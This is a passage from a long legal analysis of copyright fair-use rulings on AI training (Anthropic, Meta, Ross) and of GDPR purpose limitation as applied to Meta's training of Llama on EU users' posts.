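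In an older case, the oil company Texaco had paid for the scientific journals in its library, but its employees infringed copyright by photocopying articles for their own desk files. Copying articles for use in the laboratory might have been fair, but they rarely did that. Texaco could not justify the desk files by pointing to its laboratories.

### Anthropic's library

*Bartz v Anthropic* concerned a much larger library. According to the *Order on Fair Use* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, downloaded more than seven million books from pirate collections in 2021 and 2022. In 2024 it hired the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project to obtain "all the books in the world". He asked a few publishers about licences, let the conversations lapse, and bought millions of printed books instead. Contractors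 cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. These bulk purchases later alarmed Japanese publishers.

Anthropic put all the files in what it called a "research library" and planned to keep them forever. Engineers chose different subsets of the books to train different models. The company kept books even after deciding not to use them for training again.

The novelist Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic, which argued that it had copied their books for one use, training. The writers argued that there were at least two uses, because the company had first built a library and then trained models on parts of it. Judge William Alsup agreed with them and assessed the bought books and the pirated ones separately.

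Alsup found the training copies fair and the training "exceedingly transformative". Anthropic used the books to map statistical relationships between fragments of text so that a model could write something new, and Alsup compared this to a person reading good books and learning to write from them. He assumed, as the authors claimed, that the models had memorised their books and could have reproduced them. This did not change his ruling because the authors did not allege that Claude had ever shown infringing text to a user. Anthropic had put filters between the model and its users.

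The Munich judges who ruled on the memorised song lyrics would have disagreed, because they held that a copy inside the model infringes even if nobody sees it. Alsup's approach is more favourable to developers, but it suits companies that keep their models on their own servers. Anyone who downloads the consortium's weights can run them without a filter, so the consortium could not rely on this part of his reasoning if its model had memorised photographs.

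Alsup also found the scanning fair because Anthropic had bought each book, replaced it with a single digital copy that was easier to store and search, and shared none of the copies outside the company. He did not rely on Anthropic's argument that the scanning helped with training, so his reasoning would apply even if the company had never trained a model.

Alsup ruled that the pirated library was not fair use. Anthropic argued that these files, too, ultimately served training, but its own side had conceded at the hearing that you "can't just bless yourself by saying I have a research purpose" and then take any textbook you want. Alsup found that the company had acquired the books to have them available for whatever use might come up, and training was only one such use. Each pirated copy replaced one that Anthropic could have bought.

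One file could therefore be involved in both a fair and an unfair use. When an engineer copied a novel from the pirated library into a training set, the new copy was fair because it was used for training. Keeping the original file in the library was unfair because it was a free substitute for a bought book. Alsup doubted that a developer could excuse piracy even by training on the files at once and then deleting them, but he did not have to decide that because Anthropic had deleted nothing. He also refused to approve copies that engineers had made from the library for purposes other than training, because Anthropic had disclosed too little about them.

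Alsup was consistent in condemning a library kept for unknown future uses and approving a model built for unknown future uses. The open-ended plan did not itself make the library unlawful, since Anthropic could keep the books it had bought for any purpose. The plan only meant that the company could not use the justification for training to defend files it kept for other reasons. Approving the model did not require a justification taken from another use, because in Alsup's view the model gave nobody a substitute for the books.

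### The settlement

Alsup ordered a trial over the pirated books and then let the copyright owners sue as a class. American courts can award up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, so Anthropic risked owing tens of billions of dollars. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. The agreement covers only past conduct, and the authors can still sue over anything Claude generates.

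The payment was for the library, not for the training, which Alsup had already found lawful. Because the case ended with that payment, no appeals court will review his ruling on training. Rightholders dislike that ruling. The Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* welcomed his findings on piracy but complained that he had glossed over the effect on the market. The judge in Kadrey v Meta made much the same complaint.

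### Kadrey v Meta

Thirteen authors sued Meta over its Llama models. Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta’s Training of AI Models* (2025) recounts that Meta had taken their books without licences from "shadow libraries", which offer copyrighted works for free download. Meta had also trained the models further to stop them from repeating their training data.

According to the law reports' summary of Chhabria (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria found Meta's use of the books "highly transformative" in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. People read a novel or a memoir for pleasure or instruction, whereas Meta copied the books to build Llama, a tool that can edit an email, translate a paragraph or help with computer code. Experts who tried to make Llama reproduce the plaintiffs' books got no more than about 50 words from any one book. Llama's generality helped Meta, because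 the more things the model could do, the less its purpose resembled that of any particular book.

Unlike Alsup, Chhabria did not separate the downloads from the training. Meta downloaded the books to train Llama, so in his view the downloading shared the training's transformative purpose, although the pirate source could still matter in other ways. The two cases differ on the facts, since Alsup relied heavily on Anthropic's decision to keep its files regardless of training. But the judges also differ on the law. Alsup thought a developer had to justify the first copy by itself, while Chhabria was willing to justify it by the use that followed. Hogan Lovells' *Kadrey et. Al. v. Meta Platforms Inc*, a case summary, notes that the court let other copyright claims proceed. The main one was that Meta had also shared pirated books with other people, because the file-sharing software it used uploads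 files as well as downloading them.

Chauvet and Lam (2025) explain in *Second District Court Finds Fair Use in Evaluating Use of Copyrighted Works* that because the training was so transformative, the writers suing Meta needed to win decisively on market harm. They pointed to passages that Llama might reproduce and to licence fees that Meta had not paid. Chhabria rejected the first argument on the evidence and the second as circular, because anyone who relies on fair use avoids paying a fee, so counting the lost fee as harm would make every use harmful.

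He thought the authors had missed a much better argument, which he called market dilution. A model trained on novels can help people produce vast numbers of new ones very quickly, and readers may buy these instead of the authors' books even if the new novels copy nothing. *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (Authors Alliance, 2025) reports that he had asked about this repeatedly at the hearing. But he found that the authors had offered "no meaningful evidence" of it, so Meta won (quoted in Sookman, *Meta copyright AI success in recent legal battles*, 2025).

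Chhabria took care to limit his ruling. Skadden's *Fair Use and AI Training* (2025) quotes him as writing that "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments", and that he was not holding Meta's training lawful in general. He also suggested that dilution would make unlicensed training illegal in most cases, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (2025). That remark does not bind other judges, because he did not need it to decide the case.

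### Does competition from a model count as harm?

The plaintiffs in Alsup's court had made a version of the dilution argument, which he compared to complaining that schools teach children to write well. He said copyright does not protect authors against competition, a premise that Advocate General Szpunar shares. Chhabria replied that teaching a child is nothing like making a product that lets one person produce countless competing works. The U.S. Copyright Office had taken Chhabria's side a month earlier, in its 2025 report on generative AI training, while acknowledging that the theory was new.

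The statute's wording supports Chhabria, since it refers to the effect of the use on the work's "potential market" and does not require the effect to come through copied text. A romance novelist who loses half her readers suffers a real harm, but it is less clear that she could prove she lost them because Meta trained on copyrighted books, and not just because text generators exist. A model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books might flood the same market, and leaving her own few novels out of the training data would change almost nothing.

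Dilution also makes a model's generality count against its developer. A general-purpose model can compete with nearly everyone whose work it was trained on, whereas a narrow model that sorts medical records cannot write a rival novel. Breadth helped Meta under the purpose factor, but it could lose Meta the market factor if authors in a later case present sales figures.

### Thomson Reuters v Ross

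The first case on fair use and AI training to be argued in an appeals court concerned a much narrower system. Thomson Reuters runs Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, which are short statements of the points of law in each court opinion. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that would answer a lawyer's question with passages from court opinions, which are free to copy. Ross trained it on about 25,000 memos written by a contractor. Each memo paired a legal question with four to six passages, and the contractor drew many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes.

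Ross's finished search engine never displayed a headnote, but the trial judge, Bibas (2025), in *Memorandum Opinion*, held that copying the headnotes was not fair use. He had earlier refused to decide the question without a trial. The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit agreed with his new ruling on 29 September 2026. Writing for the court, Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, held that Ross had used the headnotes "for a highly similar purpose" and had set out to compete directly. Ross had advertised its service as an alternative to Westlaw at a similar price, and some law firms had switched.

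The court thus judged the copies by the product they led to. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* reports that Ross conceded at the hearing that its service and Westlaw's were the same to a user "at some level". Ross relied on an April 2026 ruling in which the same court found that a website was probably entitled to republish building standards word for word because it was telling people what the law is. Ross copied less openly than that website, but it lost because it did the same job as the company it copied from. In Japan or Singapore, Ross would have had a much stronger defence because its copies served only analysis.

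Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use and argues that the court misapplied the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. There may well be only a few ways to summarize a legal rule in one sentence. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), a comment for the Copyright Alliance, argues that the court's reasoning reaches well beyond legal search.

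The ruling may not reach that far. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Before the hearing, *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) had listed other differences from the Anthropic and Meta cases: the headnotes involved little creativity, and Ross competed more directly with the headnotes' owner. Alsup had already distinguished the trial ruling on similar grounds. The Third Circuit covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, so its decisions also do not bind the California courts.

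But a general-purpose model can also do legal research. If a company trains one on Westlaw's headnotes along with millions of novels, and a customer turns it into a research service for lawyers, the training looks transformative as a use of the novels but resembles Ross's as a use of the headnotes. No court has yet had to decide whether such training is one use or two. To apply *Ross* to this model, a court would have to ask, for each copyright owner, whether any of the model's many functions is the same as that of the owner's work.

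The court's clerk gave Ross, which is now defunct, until 3 November to ask for a rehearing, according to PayAuthors' *Third Circuit gives ROSS Intelligence until Nov. 3 to seek rehearing* (2026). Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reports that Ross has since asked all the court's judges to rehear the case, arguing that the three who decided it "asked the wrong question" throughout.

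### Research data that later earns money

The Copyright Office's report deals more directly with what critics call data laundering. It places uses on a spectrum rather than giving a dataset a permanent legal status that passes to whoever uses it next. Non-commercial research is likely to be fair if it does not let anyone get the works back out of the model. Copying expressive works from pirate sources to generate competing content is unlikely to be fair when the developer could have bought licences. Most training falls somewhere between these two cases.

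So a company that trains a product on the consortium's dataset would have to justify its own copies by its own purpose, and the universities' good intentions would not help it. If the company had paid for the dataset, a court following the Office could also regard the universities' copying as the first step of a commercial project, which could weaken their position. The Hamburg courts, by contrast, would have asked whether the company had a decisive influence on the consortium.

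If the universities later trained a commercial version on their stored images, an American court could judge that training as a new use, and its ruling would not affect whether the earlier research was fair. The court would weigh the four fair-use factors again and might still find the new training fair. Under Britain's section 29A, the new training would infringe automatically.

The chatbot company poses a harder problem, because it copies no photographs if the weights contain none. The photographers can then sue only the universities, and ask the court to treat the training and the free release as a single use. The Office's emphasis on overall context supports the photographers. So does Chhabria's theory, because pictures made with a free model displace photographers' sales as much as pictures made with a paid one. Alsup's approach favours the universities, since he would ask what they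 did with their own copies and leave later infringing outputs to later lawsuits. If the court treats the training and release as a single use, the universities are held responsible for products they neither made nor earned anything from.

### Judging afterwards

A court that judges each use separately does not need to decide in advance whether a project is "research". It can approve an experiment, reject a private collection of pirated books and look again when a product appears. Statutes with fixed categories handle such changes badly unless their drafters foresaw them, whereas courts can apply section 107 to language models even though nobody drafting it in 1976 was thinking of them.

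The drawback is that a developer cannot know when it starts training whether the training is lawful. That depends partly on which products people will build, whether those products will compete with the works, and what evidence an author will collect. Chhabria's ruling for Meta binds only the thirteen authors in his case, so another writer could sue over the same training run with better evidence and win.

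The developer can control whether it buys the books, deletes files it no longer needs, tests the model for memorised text and keeps records of what it used. Alsup's separate treatment of acquisition helps, because a company knows on the day it downloads a book whether the source is a pirate site. Chhabria's approach makes the legality of the download less certain, because the later training may or may not excuse it.

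Universities risk less than companies if they wrongly judge their copying to be fair use. American law normally sets a minimum award of $750 for each registered work, so a developer that unfairly copied a million registered photographs could owe $750 million. But the Copyright Act requires courts to waive such awards against non-profit educational institutions that had reasonable grounds to believe their use was fair, and companies with the same grounds get no waiver.

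## Meta's AI training and the GDPR: reusing personal data for a model with no fixed use

In June 2024 Meta announced that it would train its Llama models on public posts by adults in the EU on its social networks, Facebook and Instagram. Some of the posts were many years old, and people had written many of them for their friends. Social networks generally take a copyright licence from their users, so the dispute was mostly about data protection. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the reuse of personal data for new purposes, and Meta wanted the posts for a general-purpose model, whose later uses nobody could list.

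### Purpose limitation and compatible reuse

Under the principle of purpose limitation in Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, an organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not process them further in ways incompatible with those purposes. Unlike the purpose tests in copyright, this rule applies to almost everyone who handles personal data, whether or not they want an exemption. The article presumes that scientific research is compatible with any earlier purpose, but Meta was building products.

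Several other rules also depend on the stated purpose. The French regulator, the CNIL, explains that an organisation may collect only the data its purpose requires, may keep them only as long as the purpose requires, and must tell people what the purpose is. A vague purpose makes all three duties easy to meet.

An organisation may reuse data for a different purpose if the two are compatible. It can skip this test if the person consents to the new use or a law provides for it. Otherwise, Article 6(4) lists five factors to consider, though others may matter too:

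1. any link between the original purpose and the new one;
2. the context in which the organisation collected the data, particularly its relationship with the people concerned;
3. the nature of the data, particularly whether they reveal sensitive matters such as health or religion;
4. the possible consequences of the new use for those people;
5. safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes.

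Suppose that in 2015 a woman in Cologne publicly posted a photo of her brother on crutches and mentioned his knee operation, so that their friends would know why he had missed a party. Ten years later, Meta wants to add the post to a training dataset.

The link between the two purposes is weak, because Meta stored the post to show it to people, not to build software that drafts letters and writes code. Meta could argue that both purposes improve its products, but that would connect almost any two things the company does. The context also counts against reuse. Hardly anyone posting in 2015 expected their posts to train a chatbot, although the woman did accept that strangers might read hers. And the photo reveals something about her brother's health, which he did not publish himself.

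The fourth factor, the possible consequences for the people whose data is reused, is the hardest to apply. Most likely, nothing will happen to the brother, because his photo is one among billions. But the model might memorise the post or make up false claims about his health, and Meta cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Meta could describe in a paragraph the likely consequences of training a spam filter on the posts, but for a general-purpose model it would have to guess what other people will build with it.

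Much therefore depends on the safeguards. Meta offered to remove some identifying details, filter the model's outputs and let users object before training began. An objection would help the woman more than her brother, because he cannot submit one for her account. For a post like hers, the five factors seem to lean against compatibility, but Article 6(4) does not say how to weigh them, and the company makes the first assessment.

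Posts written after Meta has told users about the training are an easier case. Training is then one of the purposes for which Meta collects them, so there is no further use to test for compatibility. A developer that scrapes posts from the open web can make a similar argument, because it collects them for training from the start. Oddly, Meta then has to pass a compatibility test for earlier posts that users gave it directly, while a scraper may avoid the test. The scraper still needs a legal basis for collecting the posts and has more difficulty informing the people who wrote them.

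### From the 2024 pause to the 2025 restart

Meta told its lead EU regulator, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), about the plans in March 2024 and intended to start training on 26 June. *AI hot mess* (Pesch, 2025) includes a chronology in which the privacy group noyb said on 6 June that it had complained to regulators in 11 countries. The DPC also raised concerns, and Meta postponed the training. The DPC welcomed the pause in a statement on 14 June, quoted in Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland, Hamburg DPAs take action on Meta's AI training model*.

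In September the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, for a common position on AI models. The Board adopted *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) in response that December. Meta then revised its plans, and on 14 April 2025 it announced that it would start training on 27 May, using adults' public posts, photos and comments, along with their exchanges with its AI.

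Meanwhile, Meta's account of what it was doing had changed. Pesch recounts that the first notice referred vaguely to an "AI technology". Meta then promised to use only public content, so that its AI would reflect European cultures, languages and history. But its privacy policy still mentioned AI interactions and information from third parties.

On 21 May 2025, the day before a court hearing on the plans, the DPC (2025) published a statement listing Meta's improvements. Meta had given users clearer notices, an easier objection form and more time to make their posts private. It had also strengthened its filters and its removal of identifying details, and updated its internal documents, including a "Compatibility Assessment". The DPC did not say whether it agreed with that assessment, and it did not formally approve the training. It asked Meta to report in October on how well the safeguards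 were working.

The DPC dealt with LinkedIn in a similar way. In November 2025 the DPC (2025) said it had identified risks in LinkedIn's plan to train generative models on its members' data and had made recommendations. It was more confrontational with X, opening an inquiry in 2025 into the social network's use of Europeans' data to train generative AI (DPC, 2026). With Meta and LinkedIn, the DPC negotiated safeguards before the training and did not publicly decide whether the new purpose was compatible with the old one.

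### The Cologne ruling

The consumer association of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop Meta's AI training before it started. The court refused on 23 May 2025. Because the proceedings were urgent, the judges reviewed the case only summarily. The judgment is final, according to heise online's *Urgent decision*, but the parties can still argue the matter in ordinary proceedings.

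The court focused on whether Meta had a legal basis, which the GDPR requires for every use of personal data. Meta relied on legitimate interest, which allows an organisation to use personal data when it needs to for a lawful interest of its own, unless the interests or rights of the people concerned outweigh that interest. The organisation must state the interest clearly, and the interest must be real, not speculative. Meta said it wanted to offer an assistant that could answer questions in real time, help plan a holiday, draft texts, create images and audio, and adapt to regional customs. The court found this specific enough, although everything except the regional customs would also fit most chatbots on the market.

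The court examined only the legal basis in detail. It touched on purpose limitation briefly because the association had not focused on it. The judges remarked that developers can often still comply with such principles once the AI is running. That may be true of accuracy, but it is hard to reconcile with a rule that requires an organisation to specify its purpose before it collects anything. The judges also noted that Meta had not relied on Article 6(4), and that the article does not itself permit a use. On that reading, a compatible purpose still needs a legal basis. A legitimate interest should not be enough on its own either, because Article 5(1)(b) forbids incompatible reuse.

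But the court considered much the same facts when it balanced the interests. The judges held that users should have expected AI training only for posts made from 26 June 2024, the start date Meta had first announced. Before then, few people had known what AI training involved, and Meta's own terms protected users against scraping. The court thought training a model went far beyond the general product improvement that users might have expected. It also noted the Hamburg regulator's distinction between AI that improves an existing service and a standalone model open to everyone. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the regulator also argued that posts visible only after logging in are not public.

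The court nevertheless allowed Meta to use the older posts, because their authors could object or make them private and Meta needed large amounts of data. The judges also gave weight to the EU's declared aim of leading the world in trustworthy AI. The court acknowledged that people who appear in someone else's posts could not protect themselves by objecting or making the posts private. It considered the intrusion on them fairly minor, partly because one person's details are unlikely to stand out in so much data.

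The judges did not weigh harms the finished AI might cause, such as disinformation and manipulation. They said these were not yet sufficiently foreseeable and that people could take action against them separately. The Hamburg Regional Court had reasoned similarly about LAION's dataset. The argument works less well in data protection, because Article 6(4) expressly requires developers to consider the possible consequences of the new use. If developers could disregard those consequences because a model has too many possible uses, the test would be easiest to pass for the most general models.

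Pesch makes a related criticism, pointing out that the judgment never mentions Llama. She thinks the court did not realise that Meta was training a general-purpose model, which others could use for hiring or administrative decisions. This is slightly overstated, since the judges adopted the Hamburg regulator's point about standalone models and recognised that an unforeseeable number of people could use the AI. But they considered this only when assessing what users expected and whether the model might reveal their data, and did not ask what those people might use the model for.

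The brother's photo raises a further problem, because the GDPR bans the processing of health data unless a specific exception applies. One exception covers information that people have clearly made public about themselves, but his sister posted the photo, not him. The court held that for data like his, which Meta was not looking for, the ban would apply only once he asked for the data to be removed. It borrowed this rule from an EU judgment about search engines, and argued that a literal reading would make training on large amounts of data impossible in Europe. But a search engine can remove a link within a day, while the court accepted that data can be deleted from a trained model only to a limited extent. Meta told the judges that it would leave such data out of future training, so that the information would fade.

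After the ruling, the Hamburg regulator dropped his own plan to intervene against Meta, citing the need for a consistent European position. A Dutch foundation called SOMI brought a second case in Schleswig-Holstein after training had begun. The court dismissed it in August 2025, reasoning that SOMI had known of the plans since April and had waited too long for an urgent application. Pesch replies that Meta's plans were unclear in April and that important details emerged only at the Cologne hearing. Anyone who wants to challenge a purpose must therefore act before training begins, when the company has disclosed the least about it.

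### Stating a purpose when the uses are unknown

Regulators have tried to make purpose limitation workable for models whose uses are decided later. The CNIL distinguishes these from systems whose use is known during development, where that use also sets the purpose of development. For example, an organisation that collects photos of train passengers to train software that measures crowding has a clear purpose for both development and deployment. The CNIL still treats the two as separate operations, each needing its own legal basis and its own information for the people whose data is used.

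If nobody has chosen a use, as with most general-purpose models, the developer must state the type of system and the capabilities it can reasonably foresee. The CNIL rejects "development of a generative AI model" because it names no capabilities, and developing a model to identify a person's age because it does not specify the type of system. It accepts the development of a large language model that can answer questions, write emails, reports and code, translate, summarise, classify texts and analyse feelings. As good practice, it recommends that developers also name the riskiest foreseeable capabilities and any functions the design rules out.

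The accepted purpose describes nearly every large language model. It covers what the model can do rather than how anyone will use it, and a developer can satisfy the CNIL by listing more capabilities. A long list informs people but does not restrict the developer much. That information can still be useful. If a company trains a voice model that can infer a speaker's age and gender, it has to say so, and people who would not mind a transcription tool may object to that one. The CNIL also expects developers to consider the risks of reasonably possible deployments, even those by other organisations.

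The UK's ICO took a similar position in its 2024 consultation, which set out "emerging thinking" rather than final guidance. It warned that a developer with a purpose as broad as developing a generative AI model will struggle to explain why it needs particular kinds of personal data. The ICO separates building a model from building an application because a developer without a purpose for each stage cannot assess whether the data are necessary, whether their use is lawful, and whether people could reasonably expect it.

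This separation means the compatibility test applies more often. Developers often reuse an expensive dataset to train another model, and the ICO thinks they must check whether the new training is compatible with the reason they collected the data. A key factor is what people could reasonably expect when the processing began. The check may be easier for a company like Meta, which can notify its users, than for one that scraped strangers' data.

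The separation also disadvantages people like the brother. If the purpose of training is fulfilled once the model exists, the developer can justify training by pointing to the model's general usefulness. A company that later builds a tool for assessing insurance claims must justify only its own processing, which may involve none of the training data. Both steps can then be lawful without anyone having asked whether a holiday photo or a hospital story should have contributed to that tool. The CNIL's advice to consider likely deployments during development reduces this gap, but it is only a recommendation.

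### When unlawful training taints a model

The EDPB accepted in an opinion that legitimate interest can justify developing and deploying AI models, and gave a conversational assistant for users as one example. Users' reasonable expectations matter in the balancing test, and they depend partly on how people might use the model later. But the Board did not analyse the compatibility test in Article 6(4), saying only that it may be relevant and that regulators should assess whether it applies.

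The opinion goes further on the question of what happens after a developer has trained a model without a valid legal basis. The answer depends on whether the model is anonymous. For that, the chance of extracting training data about individuals, or of obtaining such data through ordinary queries, must be insignificant, taking into account all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. The Board considered three scenarios:

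| Scenario | Does the model still contain personal data? | Who deploys it? | Effect of the unlawful training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | The developer | Regulators decide case by case, partly according to whether development and deployment have separate purposes |
| 2 | Yes | Another organisation | The deployer should have checked whether the developer trained the model lawfully |
| 3 | No, the developer has made it anonymous | Either | The GDPR does not apply to running the model, so the earlier breach should not affect it |

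In the first scenario, a regulator can order the developer to delete the unlawfully processed data, which also prevents the developer from using the data in deployment. If the developer relies on legitimate interest for the deployment, its earlier breach is a factor in the balancing test. In the second scenario, the deployer should check where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has already found an infringement. This check has to be more thorough when the risk to the people in the training data is greater.

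Suppose the university consortium had no legal basis for using photographs of recognisable people. If users can get the model to reveal information about those people, the hospital and the chatbot company are also handling personal data, and each should have checked how the consortium obtained it. If users cannot, both may keep using the model. The Munich ruling on song lyrics similarly made later users' position depend on what the weights retain. But that ruling concerned nine identified songs, whereas in data protection a few people whose data can be extracted may be enough to make the whole model non-anonymous.

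In the third scenario, once the model is anonymous, the purpose for which its developer collected the data no longer restricts how anyone uses the model. This is because the GDPR covers only personal data, and an anonymous model contains none. Still, someone whose posts helped train software for rejecting job applicants might reasonably feel that her data was used in a way she never accepted. Some scholars therefore want a separate purpose rule for the models themselves.

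Even if the model is anonymous, regulators can still fine the developer for the training or order it to erase part of the dataset, the whole dataset or even the model. They must consider whether such an order is proportionate, including whether it is technically and financially feasible and whether retraining would solve the problem. The EDPB notes that national rules may be stricter. Italy's data protection code, for instance, bars anyone from using data processed in breach of the rules.

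The three scenarios deal only with developers that lacked a legal basis, and the Board said that it was not analysing other infringements. A company could have a legitimate interest in training a model but still breach Article 5(1)(b) because the reuse was incompatible with the original purpose. A critic of Meta's use of old posts would most want to prove this breach, but the opinion does not settle whether it affects later deployment.

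### Can the principle work for machine learning?

Biega and Finck, who defend purpose limitation against calls to abandon it, think that it and its companion, data minimisation, can survive in data-driven systems, but they see four practical problems:

1. computer scientists lack agreed ways to measure compliance, and practitioners lack concrete guidance;
2. the principles can conflict with others, since using less data may make a system less accurate for some groups than for others;
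3. removing personal data from a trained model is expensive;
4. regulators do not enforce the law enough.

None of these problems makes the principle incoherent. One proposed technique predicts how much a system's performance will improve with more data, so that collection can stop when further gains would be small. A streaming service could use this to decide how many ratings it needs to recommend films well. Llama has no single job, so its developer can always name a task that needs more data. The French list of capabilities would help set a stopping point only if it were short.

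Others doubt that these principles restrain anyone. The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops, whom Biega and Finck quote, suggested in 2014 that nobody who looked at actual practice could believe in a principle of data minimisation. Purpose limitation may likewise become a formality if a company can write a broad purpose into its terms and go on as before. *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (Cole, 2026) reports such a change to Meta's terms for business accounts. In October 2026 Meta allowed itself to use content from businesses' websites to "provide, develop, improve, research, train, and maintain the integrity of" its products. After protests, it removed the word "train" and limited the clause to advertising and business products, but kept wide scope to develop products with the content. Meta paused the new terms in early November, according to *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta's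 New AI Training Terms. Now, They're On Pause* (Cole, 2026). These terms cover much more than personal data, but they show that a list of purposes excludes little if the company may write it as broadly as it likes.

The Meta case supports both views to some extent. If Meta had not been required to justify a new purpose, it would probably have started in June 2024, without the improved objection form or the additional safeguards. The eleven-month delay also gave users time to act. But no regulator or court publicly tested whether the new purpose was compatible with the one for which the old posts were collected, and the one court that found the use unexpected allowed it anyway. The purpose limitation principle has so far mainly given regulators a reason to negotiate.

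Pesch suggests a stricter sequence, arguing that companies could lawfully train and test models solely for research, then use the results to show regulators the risks before using personal data for products. This would give courts the evidence that was missing in Cologne. Someone would also have to make sure that the research model does not itself become the product, because a company that has just spent millions on training it would be tempted to use it that way.

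### What Article 88c would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. One amendment would add Article 88c to the GDPR, confirming that organisations may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI systems and models. Under the Commission's draft, the clause would not apply where another law requires consent, and people's interests, especially children's, could still outweigh the developer's. Developers would have to limit the data they select, guard against disclosure of data that remain in the model, be more transparent, and let people object unconditionally.

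For Meta, the clause would mostly write the existing position into law, since the Cologne court and the EDPB already accept legitimate interest as a possible basis for AI training. Opponents would find it harder to argue that building a model can never be a legitimate interest, but they could still argue that a particular dataset was unnecessary or that people's rights outweighed the developer's interest.

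The clause would strengthen the right to object in law. At present, people must normally give reasons relating to their own situation, and an organisation can refuse if it has compelling grounds. The form that Cole describes asks users why they object, although the users she reports on had their objections approved. An unconditional right would also cover people without an account. It would not solve the brother's problem, because he would first have to discover that Meta held the photo, and Meta would have to find every picture of him.

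Article 88c would not remove the duty to specify a purpose or declare AI training compatible with the data's original purpose. Meta's interest is in offering a better assistant, while its purpose is what it does with a particular post to achieve that. A company could satisfy Article 88c and still breach Article 5(1)(b) by reusing posts from 2015 in a way that Article 6(4) does not allow.

In practice, the distinction may be hard to maintain. The clause covers developing and operating AI together, while the ICO and the CNIL call for a separate assessment of each stage. A developer could read the wording as approval for one continuous activity called "AI", with a single interest behind it. The safeguards in Article 88c also resemble the fifth factor in Article 6(4), so a company that provides them will argue that its reuse is compatible as well. A regulator that disagreed would have to rely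 on the other four factors, including the consequences of the reuse, which it would have to judge without knowing how a general-purpose model will be used.

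## What counts as scientific research: the European guidelines and the Digital Omnibus

Meta was building products, so it had to write an assessment of whether training a chatbot on its users' old posts was compatible with the original purpose of those posts. An organisation that reuses personal data for scientific research can skip that step if it adopts suitable safeguards. Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR does not treat such reuse as incompatible with the original purpose, a rule lawyers call the presumption of compatibility.

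The GDPR's articles do not define scientific research. Under the preamble, the term should be read broadly to include technological development, applied research and privately funded research. A model developer could claim to be doing all three. The presumption could cover very little AI training or nearly all of it, depending on how courts and regulators interpret the term. In 2026 the EU's data protection regulators proposed one interpretation in guidelines, while its legislators debated another in the Digital Omnibus.

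### Six factors

The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) set out the regulators' interpretation of scientific research. The Board adopted them for public consultation on 15 April. The consultation ran until 25 June (Hogan Lovells, 2026), and the Board does not appear to have adopted a final version since.

The Board repeats its earlier warning that the concept "may not be stretched beyond its common meaning". From research codes, an OECD manual and other EU laws it then derives six factors:

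1. The work follows the methods of its field, for example under a research plan, and tests a hypothesis. Exploratory work may have a stated objective instead.
2. The researchers keep to the ethical standards of their field, which include respect for people's autonomy and the idea that participants consent to take part.
3. The researchers aim for verifiable results and let others criticise their hypotheses, methods, data and conclusions, normally after peer review. They share the results, though they may protect trade secrets and intellectual property.
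4. The researchers work independently. They choose their own questions and methods and are free to publish. They have academic or scientific qualifications, or work under somebody who does.
5. The work aims to add to society's general knowledge and wellbeing. It may also serve commercial interests.
6. The work could add to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in new ways. Independent experts can assess this, for instance when they consider a grant application.

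If a project meets all six factors, the organisation can presume that it is scientific research. If a factor is missing, the organisation may still qualify for the exemption, but it loses that presumption and has to justify calling the project scientific research and be able to prove its case. This becomes harder with each missing factor, though the Board does not call any single one indispensable. The burden of proof falls on the organisation seeking the exemption, whereas in the Hamburg case the photographer had to prove that a company controlled LAION.

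Companies can qualify. The Board gives the example of a pharmaceutical company that tests a drug for a rare disease. Qualified researchers run the trial, an ethics committee reviews the plan and a journal publishes the results, so the trial is research even though the company hopes to sell the drug. An online retailer that analyses its customers' purchases to plan its marketing is not doing research, because its marketing staff are not independent researchers, it doesn't share the results and its only aim is its own profit.

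### A training run under the six factors

In its chapter on what research means, the Board gives only one example about AI. A start-up that wants to study bias in generative models teams up with a university faculty and wins a grant that requires scientific methods, ethical review and publication. The university's ethics board reviews the project, and the partners publish a peer-reviewed paper. The Board treats this as research even though the start-up may use the results commercially. It does not specify whether the partners train a model or only examine existing ones, so the example is little help to a developer that wants to use millions of people's posts as training data.

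A company that wants to train its next general-purpose model on ten years of its users' posts would do well on some of the factors. Its engineers, many of whom have doctorates, plan the run in detail, record their experiments and predict how performance will improve with scale, which amounts to testing a hypothesis. The run may add to scientific knowledge if it uses a new training method, but it probably won't if it only updates last year's model with newer posts.

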